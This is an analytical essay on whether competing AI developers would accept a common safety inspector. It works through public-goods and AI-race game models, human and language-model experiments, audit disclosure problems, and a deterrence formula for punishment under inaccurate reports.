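# Whether AI developers would delegate safety inspection to a central auditor

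## The safety dilemma between AI developers and what delegating inspection means

Under central auditing, one organisation examines the safety practices of several competing AI companies and, in stronger versions, penalises those that fall short. Other industries have such bodies. For example, every American brokerage firm must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by industry fees and examines and fines its members. In April 2026, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had no comparable body, and *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposed that Congress create one.

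A statute would force competing developers to accept a common inspector. Whether they would accept one voluntarily is harder to answer and depends on what each stands to gain or lose. De Neufville and Baum reviewed the research on such problems in AI. De Neufville's summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* lists the three main types of proposed solution they found: government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community. An inspector that the companies choose for themselves is a form of self-organisation, though a government may be involved indirectly.

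### Why competing developers may take too little care

Careful AI development takes money and time for data curation, testing and research into social effects, and it sometimes means delaying or abandoning a release (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*). A company recovers part of this because customers pay more for safe products and courts and regulators penalise unsafe ones. Askell and colleagues expect these rewards to be weaker in AI than in most industries, because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it.

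Competition makes matters worse. Suppose one company trims its safety work to move faster. Its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places get worse, which gives the rivals a reason to trim as well. If they all do it, each ends up roughly where it would have stood anyway, with a riskier system. Askell and colleagues class this "race to the bottom" as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that it gains by not cooperating. They use "cooperate" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and "defect" to mean letting it drop. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete over everything else. A *safety dilemma* is a slightly narrower form of this problem, in which every developer gains if all take care, but each gains more by cutting its own care.

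Developers describe their own position in similar terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a race to the bottom can make the risks of AI more acute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called the commercial competition behind it "very real", though he also thinks that a reputation for care attracts recruits and so leads rivals to raise their standards. Thomas recounts that Anthropic abandoned a safety guarantee for new models and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Such statements are weak evidence on their own, since a company that wanted to cut safety work for other reasons would have a motive to blame its rivals. But they fit the incentives that Askell and colleagues had worked out seven years earlier.

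### Five developers with 20 units each

A small numerical example makes the dilemma exact. Five developers each hold 20 units of resources (money, staff time, computing power). Each decides how much to put into safety and keeps the rest. The units that go into safety grow by a factor of 1.6, and all five developers share the result equally, whoever paid. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, used this payoff rule in a laboratory experiment that had nothing to do with AI; the five developers are an adaptation of it. If developer *i* contributes *g*ᵢ, it ends up with

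20 − *g*ᵢ + (1.6 ÷ 5) × (the sum of all five contributions).

When all five contribute everything, the pot of 100 grows to 160 and each developer receives 32. When nobody contributes, each keeps its 20. If four contribute everything and one holds back, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each developer receives 25.6. The one that held back also keeps its 20, for a total of 45.6.

| Developers that contribute 20 | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
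|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | – |
| 4 | 25.6 | 45.6 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 39.2 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 32.8 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 26.4 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A developer that spends a unit on safety gets back only 0.32, a net loss of 0.68, while the other four gain 1.28 between them. Withholding all 20 units therefore leaves a developer 13.6 better off than spending them, whatever the other four do. A purely selfish developer contributes nothing, and five of them end with 20 each instead of the 32 they would have had if all had contributed fully. The table also shows that four careful developers still end with 25.6 each when the fifth contributes nothing, which is more than the 20 they would have if nobody took care. If only three take care, they end with 19.2 each, slightly less than 20.

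The least obvious assumption is that one company's care benefits its rivals. *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece in Live Science, offers a reason by describing the largest AI firms as hostages of one another. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the whole American nuclear industry suffered for failures at one site. An AI company could likewise lose customers or face harsh new laws because of another company's accident. Equal shares are a simplification, because some developers would lose more than others from a rival's disaster, and one or two might profit from it.

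The example has no winner, but in a real race the first company to build a system may gain market share, scarce talent and customers who find it costly to switch. If the prize is large enough, a developer might prefer a careless race to a careful one, and formal race models examine this possibility. Askell and colleagues note that companies arriving late often do better than the pioneers, and that AI development may be a lasting contest to stay ahead rather than a race with a finishing line. They analyze the more pessimistic case, where being first carries at least a moderate advantage.

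Real developers are also unequal. A company far ahead of its rivals has less reason to trade safety for speed than one with a close rival, and the same inspection may burden a small company more than a large one.

The table also leaves out people outside the industry. The 32 units are what the developers get, and a level of care that suits all five of them may still be too low for everybody else. Cooperation between competitors can also hurt the public. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which the companies would all gain by stopping but their customers would lose. Cooperation on safety is different only to the extent that carelessness harms outsiders as well as the companies.

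Two more simplifications affect how strong the temptation is. The example assumes that every developer knows exactly what its safety spending achieves, but real developers have trouble measuring the safety of their own systems and may be overconfident about it. The example also leaves out liability law, regulation and customer demand, which reward a company for taking care. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are why drug companies, which also profit from speed, don't race to the bottom on safety. Such pressures would raise the 0.32 that a developer gets back from each unit it spends on safety. If that figure reached 1, the dilemma would disappear and developers wouldn't need an inspector to solve it.

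### Observability, sanctions and institutions

*Observability* is how accurately one party can learn how much care another has taken. Nicklisch and colleagues quantify it as *signal accuracy*, λ (lambda), the probability that a report on someone's behaviour is true. At λ = 1 every report is correct. At λ = 0.9 one report in ten, on average, shows a contribution that the person didn't make, and readers can't tell which reports are wrong.

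A *sanction* is a penalty for breaking a rule, such as a fine, a suspension or, in laboratory experiments, a deduction from a participant's earnings. The *deterrent punishment* is the smallest penalty that makes cutting care unprofitable. In the five-developer example with perfect information, the break-even penalty is 13.6 units, which is what a developer gains by withholding its contribution.

An *institution* here is a set of rules about who may inspect and who may punish. The experiment had three. Under a *central authority*, only one party could punish members of the group. Under *mutual punishment*, members punished one another directly, at their own expense. Under the third, nobody could punish anyone. Participants chose which of the three to enter, which made the institutions *endogenous*. An institution is endogenous when the people it binds have chosen it, whether by vote or by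 moving to it. FINRA, by contrast, is compulsory for brokers, so its record can show how a common inspector works but not that brokers would have signed up freely.

### Four degrees of delegation

Developers can hand over control of inspection gradually. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers halt work when models prove dangerous in testing, and describes four versions of the scheme, from voluntary pauses under public pressure, to a collective agreement, to a single auditor for several developers, to a legal duty to pause. Inspection schemes in general can be graded in a similar way, by who controls the inspector and who can impose penalties.

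The lowest step is for a developer to publish its own safety reports. Outsiders learn something from these, but they have to trust the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They think more openness wouldn't fully solve this, because many of the relevant details are confidential for good reasons and take an expert to interpret.

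A developer can go much further than writing its own report by hiring an auditor. In frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a leading developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. But developers usually grant this access through individual contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and they can strongly influence the audit's timing, scope and publication.

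A developer can hire its own auditor and still grant it broad access and editorial independence. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside experts with ongoing, employee-like access who would check whether the company kept to its safety practices. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), the evaluators would have desks and access badges, and Anthropic would have no editorial control over their main findings. Anthropic would still be hiring its own auditor, because it made the commitment alone and the commitment binds no one else. Six companies that agreed under a White House accord to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 would also be hiring their own (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

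The next step up is an *inspection body*, one organisation that examines the safety practices of several competing developers on the same terms. No single developer can change those terms or replace the inspector after an awkward finding. A body that only inspects cannot impose penalties, so in the example its report does not change the careless developer's 45.6 unless someone else, such as a customer, an insurer or a government, reacts to it. In the single-auditor version of *Coordinated Pausing*, the developers also promise to pause if any model fails, but they have to carry out the promise themselves.

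The highest level of delegation is a common body that both inspects and punishes. Thomas bases this body on FINRA, which monitors brokerage firms, investigates suspected violations, and can impose fines, order restitution, suspend a firm or permanently bar it from the business. Firms can appeal within FINRA, then to the federal securities regulator and finally to the courts. In Thomas's AI version, a developer that released a model without completing the required tests could be fined or have that model suspended.

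Only the two kinds of common body amount to central auditing. The dilemma arises between developers, so a careful developer needs some assurance about its rivals, which an auditor in its own offices can't give. Even if all five developers hired the same firm, each would have a separate contract that it could renegotiate on weaker terms or let lapse. Amodei makes a similar distinction in his plan, in which one company can embed evaluators on its own but common safety standards require coordination across the industry. Whether an audit is central doesn't determine how deep it goes, since a company can commission a very searching audit of itself and a common body can do a shallow one.

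A few proposals fall in between. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could hold auditors to account, for instance by revoking their accreditation, but developers would still hire their own auditors. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), three companies were planning a standards body without government oversight. That body would count as central auditing only if it examined developers itself.

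### The argument for delegation

The case that developers would accept a common body that inspects and punishes rests on five premises.

1. Each developer prefers that all take care to none doing so.
2. Developers cannot enforce care on one another, because they cannot see it.
3. A common body could detect carelessness and punish it well enough to deter it.
4. Each developer does better inside the arrangement than outside it.
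5. Developers can trust the body not to punish the careful, favour a rival or leak secrets.

Developers have a motive to delegate because they all prefer that everyone be careful (premise 1). The example is built so that this holds, since 32 is more than 20. They bring in a third party because they can't easily observe each other's safety spending (premise 2). If they could, the five could keep the power to punish a careless rival themselves.

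Premise 3 requires less of a body that only inspects, because that body needs to detect carelessness but can leave the response to others. A body that also punishes must make a careless developer expect to lose at least the 13.6 units it gained.

Premise 4 doesn't follow from premise 1. All five developers may sincerely want everyone to take care, but if four of them join a body that enforces full contributions, the fifth gets 32 by joining and 45.6 by staying out. A developer that stays outside while its rivals join is a *hold-out*, and something has to make that position less attractive than it is in the table. Perhaps the others refuse to start without it, so that holding out yields only 20. Or its *outside option*, meaning what it can expect if it doesn't join, may include regulation and lawsuits that cost more than membership. Thomas doubts that consent is enough. He objects to a Californian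 bill, which would offer liability benefits to companies that let licensed private organisations verify them, on the grounds that a voluntary scheme can't stop the competition that leads companies to underinvest in safety. He would make membership compulsory, so premise 4 would no longer matter.

Premise 5 is about the inspector's own conduct. An authority that can fine careless developers can also fine careful ones, by mistake or out of malice, and an inspector with access to five competitors knows things about each that the other four would want to learn. A developer could accept the rest of the argument and still refuse inspection because of these risks.

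## Whether developers in a race want everyone to be safe

The five-developer example had no prize for finishing first. Such a prize makes Premise 1, that each developer would rather everyone be careful than no one, less certain. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race with such a prize. Several later studies extend the model, including an experiment with human players.

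### The race model step by step

Two teams compete for supremacy in some field of AI. The race takes *W* rounds at the safe pace, and in every round each team either follows the safety procedures or ignores them. What that choice is worth depends on six quantities:

- *b*, the market benefit of a round, which comes from products that the teams sell along the way. They share it in proportion to their speed.
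- *c*, the cost of a round of safety work, which only a safe team pays.
- *s*, the speed of an unsafe team. A safe team has speed 1, so an unsafe team needs only *W*/*s* rounds.
- *B*, the prize for finishing first, which is much larger than *b*. Teams that tie split it.
- The disaster risk, meaning the probability that a team which is always unsafe suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained. A team that cuts corners in half of its rounds runs half the risk.
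- The chance of exposure, meaning the probability in each round that an unsafe team is found out. Nobody then uses its product, so it earns no market benefit in that round.

For a short race, Han and colleagues set *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *B* = 10,000 and *W* = 100, with a 0.5 chance of exposure. We can use these values to calculate what each team earns per round on average when the disaster risk is 0.6.

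If both teams are safe, they tie, and each gets half the prize, worth 50 per round. Each also earns 2 from the market and pays 1 for safety, for a total of 51. If one team is unsafe, it finishes in 67 rounds instead of 100 and takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round. The market adds 1.2 after allowing for exposure. But the team has only a 0.4 probability of keeping all this, so its expected payoff is 60.5. Its safe rival gets no prize and earns 1.8 per round from the market. If both are unsafe, they tie sooner, and each would earn 76.5 without a disaster, but the risk of disaster lowers the expected payoff to 30.6.

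The same arithmetic works for other levels of risk:

| Disaster risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 61.2 | 121.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 30.6 | 60.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 51 | 23.0 | 45.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 1.8 |

At a risk of 0.6, the teams face a safety dilemma like the one with 20 units, because 51 is between 30.6 and 60.5.

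Exposure barely matters in this race because an exposed team loses that round's sales but keeps its chance at the prize. Even certain exposure would only lower the 60.5 to 60. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher version, in which an exposed team loses its sales in later rounds too, and the results for the short race stayed the same. An inspector that only published its findings would do little to deter a team that wanted to cut corners, unless publication could also reduce the team's chance at the prize.

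### When developers would all gain from care

Whether premise 1 holds in the short race depends on the disaster risk and the speed advantage. When the prize dwarfs market income, both teams do better under universal care if

disaster risk > 1 − 1/*s*.

The right-hand side is the share of development time that a team saves by ignoring safety. With *s* = 1.5 that share is one third, so developers prefer everyone to be safe once the risk exceeds 0.33. The threshold is just over 0.09 if ignoring safety makes a team only 10% faster, and 0.5 if it doubles the team's speed.

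Premise 1 is false in the model when the risk is below the threshold. At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe teams earn 61.2 each per round and two safe ones earn 51, so a body that enforced safety would lower each team's payoff by 10.2 per round. Han and colleagues call the range below the threshold the innovation zone and warn that regulation there would lower welfare.

Above the threshold, developers want universal care but may not get it. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 teams that race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Safe conduct then spreads more easily than unsafe conduct only if it earns more against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. At a risk of 0.6 it earns much less, since the two safe payoffs add up to 52.8 and the two unsafe ones to 91.1. In the short race, safe conduct earns more only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78. Han and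 colleagues call the range between 0.33 and 0.78 the dilemma zone, where developers would gain from universal care but end up careless. Above 0.78, most teams are safe without any enforcement.

In the upper part of the dilemma zone, from a risk of about two thirds upwards, a team whose rival is safe does better by staying safe too. At a risk of 0.7, for example, it earns 51 by staying safe and 45.4 by cutting corners. It cuts corners only if it expects its rival to cut them. It therefore mainly needs assurance that the rival is safe, which a body that only inspects could provide. In the lower part of the zone, each team earns more by cutting corners even when it knows the other is safe, so inspection has to come with a penalty.

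More competitors increase the temptation to cut corners. If five teams all stay safe, each gets a fifth of the prize, but a team that cuts corners alone gets all of it. With five teams and the same speed advantage, Han and colleagues find that the dilemma zone runs from a risk of 0.33 to 0.94. Under their payoffs, ignoring the small market income, cutting corners against four careful rivals is the better choice up to a risk of about 0.87, so assurance that the others are being careful would rarely be enough on its own for a group of that size.

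The 0.78 and 0.94 also depend on teams copying one another over many races, which is an odd way to model an industry with a handful of leading companies and perhaps one decisive race. The 0.33 only compares what developers earn if all are safe with what they earn if none are, so it doesn't depend on imitation.

But that comparison has its own weakness, because Han and colleagues average payoffs per round. The same prize therefore counts for 50% more when a team reaches it in two thirds of the time. If payoffs are added up over the whole race instead, two safe teams earn 5,100 each, and two unsafe teams earn the same only if they escape disaster. Any risk of disaster then makes it better for both teams to be safe, and the innovation zone disappears. So whether a developer prefers a race in which everyone is careless depends on how much it gains when all the teams finish sooner. It may gain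 something, since a company that pays for staff and computing power every month would rather finish early even if its rivals do too, but half the prize seems a high estimate.

In the model, "welfare" means the average payoff of the racers. In one extension, a disaster also destroys part or all of the safe rival's earnings. This doesn't change the thresholds for a short race, because a safe team that has lost to an unsafe one has almost no earnings left to destroy. No version includes customers or bystanders. The finding that enforced safety lowers welfare at a risk of 0.2 is therefore evidence about what developers would want, but much weaker evidence about what they should be allowed to do.

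Nobody knows the real disaster risk either. Two developers that agree on everything else can estimate it on opposite sides of the threshold, and then only one of them has a reason to want a common inspector. I expect these differences in estimated risk to determine who accepts premise 1 more than how much each developer cares about safety.

Han and colleagues also model a race of a million rounds, in which the prize shrinks to 0.01 per round and the teams earn their income mainly from the market. They include a conditionally safe team, which starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. In a short race, such a team copies too late, because its unsafe rival already has the lead. Over a million rounds, it can respond to unsafe behaviour almost at once, and safe behaviour spreads. With no chance of exposure, conditional safety prevails from a risk of 0.25, although developers would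 earn more if everyone were unsafe up to a risk of 0.5. Han and colleagues conclude that a long race can have too much safety. That conclusion depends on an odd assumption in the payoffs, that a conditionally safe team faces no disaster risk when it retaliates by cutting corners. When they let a disaster hit both teams equally, the two thresholds coincide at 0.5 and there is no longer too much safety.

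### Letting the racers commit

A regulator rarely knows in advance whether a race is in the dilemma zone or the innovation zone. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting the teams choose whether to commit to safety. Before a short race, each of two teams can offer to be safe in every round, and the commitment takes effect only if both offer. A team that cuts corners is penalized with a loss of speed only if it had committed to safety.

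Either the betrayed rival or an outside institution can impose this penalty. In the main examples, it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe team. A rival that punishes also slows itself down, by 0.3 in some examples and by 1 in others, which stops it completely. Committing also lowers a team's payoff each round, because the team gives up its other options.

The version with punishment by rivals has five types of team:

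- teams that commit, keep their word and punish cheats;
- teams that commit and keep their word but leave the punishing to others, a case of second-order free riding;
- teams that commit and cheat;
- teams that decline and cut corners openly;
- teams that decline and are safe anyway.

Which type prevails depends on the disaster risk. At low risk, most teams decline to commit and cut corners. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the punishers prevail. At higher risks, teams are safe without committing, so the commitment improves safety only at intermediate risks.

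It works there because punishers and other committed teams act safely only if their rival also commits. At a risk of 0.6, a team that declines therefore ends up in a race where both teams are unsafe, which is worth about 31 per round, while two teams that commit get about 51 before the cost of committing. At a risk of 0.2, the unsafe race is worth about 61, so teams decline to commit, and nobody punishes them because they have broken no promise. This is why Han and colleagues find that commitments avoid over-regulation. A penalty on all unsafe conduct suppresses risk-taking even at low risk if it is severe and costs little to impose.

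Punishment still has to be effective. If it slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams commit and then cheat. An outside institution gets similar results without any racer having to slow down to punish another, but halving its penalty weakens the effect in the dilemma zone. The model leaves out the cost of running the institution.

Of the race models, this one is the most encouraging for central auditing, because developers voluntarily accept an institution that can punish them. But having only two teams removes most of the hold-out problem. One refusal cancels the whole agreement, so a team can't stay outside while its rival remains bound. With five developers, four might go ahead without the fifth, and the model doesn't cover how many members such a coalition would need. The freedom to decline also looks less attractive once outsiders can be hurt, because developers would decline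 whenever the risk was low enough for them, even if it was too high for outsiders.

### Unequal racers

The teams so far have been identical. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, give them different numbers of competitors, because some firms compete in many markets and others in few. The researchers place the teams on a network and let each team race against its neighbours and copy them.

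A regular grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, changes almost nothing. A network with a few highly connected hubs makes unsafe conduct much rarer in the short race and shrinks but doesn't remove the dilemma zone. Hubs also tend to be safe in the short race, and other teams follow them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues force the best-connected teams to be safe, much of the remaining population becomes safe too. In a long race, forcing one such team in a population of a thousand is usually enough to make everyone safe, even at risks where the teams would earn more by being careless.

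This effect would suggest inspecting a few central companies first, but it depends on hubs earning more because they run more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each team's earnings by its number of competitors, the results look much like those for identical teams. The leading AI developers also mostly compete directly with one another, which resembles the original model more than a network of a thousand firms. These results don't cover inequality in skill or speed.

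### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants play companies competing one-on-one in a small version of a technological race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

A safe choice moved a player 1 step forward and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. In each round, the players earned 1 unit each if both chose safe and 2 units each if both chose unsafe. If one chose safe and the other unsafe, the safe player earned 0.6 and the unsafe player 2.4. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 0.2 chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player with the most steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

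A setback wiped out all of a player's earnings from the race, and only a winner or a tied player could suffer one. The probability of a setback was the share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a race of average length, two players who were always safe would get 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe could expect 61.2 units each at the 10% maximum, 27.2 at 60% and 6.8 at 90%. Premise 1 therefore held by a wide margin in the 60% and 90% groups and narrowly failed in the 10% group.

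Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected more safe choices at 90% than at 60%, but participants chose the unsafe option 56% of the time in both groups (a standardised difference, Cohen's *d*, of −0.027). Participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict unsafe choices. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people behaved differently from the original model. Unsafe choices rose to 64% in that group, a small to moderate difference from the other two (*d* = 0.34 and 0.32).

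The rules may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. Suppose a rival is always safe and the race lasts nine rounds. A player who cuts corners once wins outright and, even when the maximum risk is 90%, has only a 10% risk of a setback. That player can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. Small cuts were tempting at every level of risk, which suggests that fear of disaster may not keep developers careful.

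Fernández Domingos and Han looked for effects of rivalry after their registered tests had failed, so these findings are exploratory. Participants were more likely to be unsafe after their rival had been. In a simple regression, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by a factor of 2.4. A fuller regression, in which the effect can vary with the participant's own last move and position, gives a factor of 1.9 for a player who had just been safe. But a similar regression with a separate baseline for each pair gives a factor of only 1.3, which narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to be unsafe anyway.

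The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of a player's lead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression leaves out the player's first move. For players who had just been unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later, though this link is weaker in the fuller regression.

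The experiment shows fairly clearly that a shared interest in safety isn't enough to make people act safely. In the two riskier groups, mutual safety paid at least twice as much as mutual carelessness, yet people chose the unsafe option more than half the time. They were playing for a few pounds in a race of about nine rounds, and a disaster hurt only the winner. A company's board would face larger stakes and would have lawyers, customers and regulators to think about.

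Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with seven language models in place of people, and added races with three to five players. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe choices reacted differently to rivals and to their position in the race, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs. Changing the required answer format could change a model's later choices, even when the rules stayed the same. Pham and colleagues limit their findings to the models, prompts and settings they tested. The study can't show how firms would behave, since a language model has no shareholders or legal liability and may not have understood the game.

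### Knowing a rival's capability and knowing its safety

When developers react to one another, knowing more about their rivals' capabilities can increase the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, finds this in a model where several teams of differing capability choose how much safety to give up for speed. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to gamble than one that sees a rival just ahead and knows that a small cut in safety might decide the race.

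Knowing whether a rival is safe, by contrast, tells a developer whether the rival is keeping its side of a bargain. The developer can then make its own care conditional on the rival's, and penalties can be aimed at the right party. At a disaster risk of 0.7 in the first table, reliable news that the rival is safe is enough for a developer to stay safe itself. But even at a risk of 0.9, a developer that learns its rival is unsafe does better by being unsafe too (7.7 against 1.8). So openness about safety helps most where developers are already careful, or where someone can penalise those who aren't.

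The human experiment can't separate the effect of knowing a rival's last choice from the effect of knowing its progress, because the screen showed players both together. An inspection body could in principle report whether a developer had followed its safety procedures without revealing how capable its systems were. That is harder when the procedures include tests for dangerous capabilities.

Most of these models make safety choices visible, and no one in any of them mistakes a careful team for a careless one. In the original race model, the public discovers carelessness only by chance, but a conditionally safe team always sees its rival's last move. In the commitment model, the rival or the institution can recognise every broken promise. Cimpeanu and colleagues leave out conditional teams, but their teams copy the conduct of successful neighbours, so they must know what it is. Both the human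 players and the language models learned their rivals' choices after every round. The exception is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which teams may know one another's capabilities but choose their safety levels without seeing anyone else's.

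## What developers can observe of each other, and how errors weaken deterrence

Developers can observe some of each other's safety work, because the leading AI companies publish a good deal about it and outside evaluators test some of their models. Premise 2, that developers cannot enforce care on one another because they cannot see it, is therefore too strong if taken literally. Enforcement depends partly on how often this information is wrong, and on whether the errors make rivals look more or less careful than they are. A developer that acts on a false report may punish a careful rival, but if it waits for certainty, it may never punish anyone.

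### What system cards and safety frameworks reveal

A *system card* is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, usually including the results of safety tests. A *safety framework* sets out which dangers the developer will test for and what it promises to do if a model turns out to be dangerous. A rival can learn from the card which dangers the developer looked at and how the model scored, and can compare the card with the framework to see whether a promised test is missing.

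Neither document shows how much care the developer took. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), system cards often give few details about how the company arrived at its results. A good score may come from months of safety work or from an easy test. A framework is only a promise that the company can rewrite, as Anthropic did when it abandoned its safety guarantee for new models. Rivals mostly see the results of a company's safety work and have to guess how much effort it made.

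Several outside evaluators reveal more under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that has them answer questions about the conditions of each evaluation and their conflicts of interest. A rival developer that reads their answers can at least judge how much weight to give the results.

### Missing, mistaken, flattering and late information

Sometimes rivals get no signal at all. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to evaluate the Astra model over five business days before its release. NPR reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule and then got only four days. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Rivals have no findings from SecureBio, good or bad, on whatever it dropped, and they know about the gap only because SecureBio disclosed it.

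Random error is a different problem, because a finding exists but may be wrong. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a larger system and then to several interacting agents, since each step adds sources of variation. Even the required answer format can affect a result, as it did for the language models that played the race game. Such effects could cause a careful developer to fail a safety test or a careless one to pass.

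Self-reports can also flatter the developer, who has some control over this kind of error. De Geest and Kingsley, in *Norm Enforcement with Incomplete Information*, studied a similar situation in the laboratory. In each group of four, two players had 30 units to spend and two had 10. In one version, players could see what the others contributed but not what they had, so a rich player could contribute 10 and pass for a poor one who had given everything. The groups punished contributions of zero heavily but mostly left contributions of 10 alone, to avoid hurting poor players who were doing their best. Players still cooperated, but less than when everyone could see who was rich.

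De Geest and Kingsley point out that players can't exploit random error in this way, because others may see a different contribution from the one a player chose as a disguise. Much like the rich players, an AI company with a large budget could do only as much safety work as a small rival can afford and publish a system card that looks just as good.

A company may redact even an outsider's report before its rivals read it. Under Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be a political and commercial question. Anthropic may use this power honestly, but a rival who reads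 the redacted report can't check whether it has.

Finally, accurate information may arrive too late. OpenAI's intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system, took place in June 2026 and became public only months later. Unless OpenAI told its rivals privately, they spent those months deciding how careful to be without knowing about the intrusion. A late report can still justify a fine, but in a short race it can't undo the lead that a careless developer has gained. System cards also tend to come late, because they usually appear with the finished model, after the developer has made most of the choices about its safety.

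Giving evaluators more time would fill some of the gaps and reduce random error, but it wouldn't stop a company from withholding results or delaying their release. Preventing that would require independent access and a deadline for disclosure.

### The deterrence formula

Signal accuracy, λ, covers only random error, but that is enough to show how inaccurate information makes punishment more expensive. Nicklisch and colleagues derived the punishment needed for deterrence at any level of accuracy.

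In their game, each of *c* group members can contribute any even number from 0 to 20, giving 11 possible levels. A report on a member's contribution is correct with probability λ. Otherwise it shows one of the other ten levels, all equally likely. Punishers respond to a report by assigning points, each of which reduces the target's payoff by 3 units and the punishers' combined payoff by 1 unit. Suppose that all the other members contribute some amount *ḡ*, that reports of *ḡ* or more go unpunished, and that the remaining member cares only about its own average payoff.

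If this member contributes a smaller amount *g*, it saves *ḡ* − *g* but loses its own share of what that money would have produced. Its gain is

(1 − 1.6 ÷ *c*) × (*ḡ* − *g*).

Now let *p*(*g*) stand for the number of points that a report of *g* attracts. A member that contributes *g* gets that report with probability λ. But a member that contributes *ḡ* may get it too, by mistake, with probability (1 − λ) ÷ 10. The chance of every other punishable report is the same in both cases. Cutting care therefore raises the chance of receiving *p*(*g*) by

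λ − (1 − λ) ÷ 10 = (11λ − 1) ÷ 10.

The punishment just deters when the extra loss it causes equals the gain from cutting care:

3 × *p*(*g*) × (11λ − 1) ÷ 10 = (1 − 1.6 ÷ *c*) × (*ḡ* − *g*).

Solving this for the punishment, and writing *s* for the contribution that the report shows, gives

*p*(*s*) = (10*c* − 16) × (*ḡ* − *s*) ÷ [3*c* × (11λ − 1)]

for any *s* below *ḡ*. In words, the punishment grows in proportion to the reported shortfall, and it has to be larger in bigger groups and when reports are less accurate. Accuracy matters twice, because errors let some careless members escape and make some careful ones suffer, and both narrow the difference between being careful and being careless. If λ falls to 1/11, the true level is no more likely to appear than any other, and no punishment can deter anyone.

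If five developers are each supposed to contribute 20, a developer reported as contributing zero must receive 680 ÷ [15 × (11λ − 1)] points. When reports are always true (λ = 1), that is 4.5 points, which removes the 13.6 units the developer gained by withholding its contribution. The number rises to 5.1 points at λ = 0.9 and 10.1 points at λ = 0.5, where the penalty is 30.2 units.

### What errors cost the careful

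If the penalties work and all five developers contribute fully, nobody deserves to be punished, but imperfect reports still cause some careful developers to suffer *contributor punishment*, meaning punishment of a developer who actually contributed at least the group average. The formula rules out *misguided punishment*, which is aimed at a developer whose report shows above-average cooperation. It can't rule out contributor punishment, because the punishers can't tell which reports are false.

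A false report about a full contributor always understates the contribution of 20 units, by an average of 11 across the ten possible false levels. At λ = 0.9, a developer reported as 20 units short receives 5.1 punishment points, so one reported as 11 units short receives 2.8. Each developer is misreported in one round out of ten, and so receives an average of 0.28 points per round. Every point destroys 4 units, 3 from the target and 1 from the punishers, so errors destroy about 1.1 units a head. This reduces the gain from cooperation from 12 units (32 instead of 20) to 10.9.

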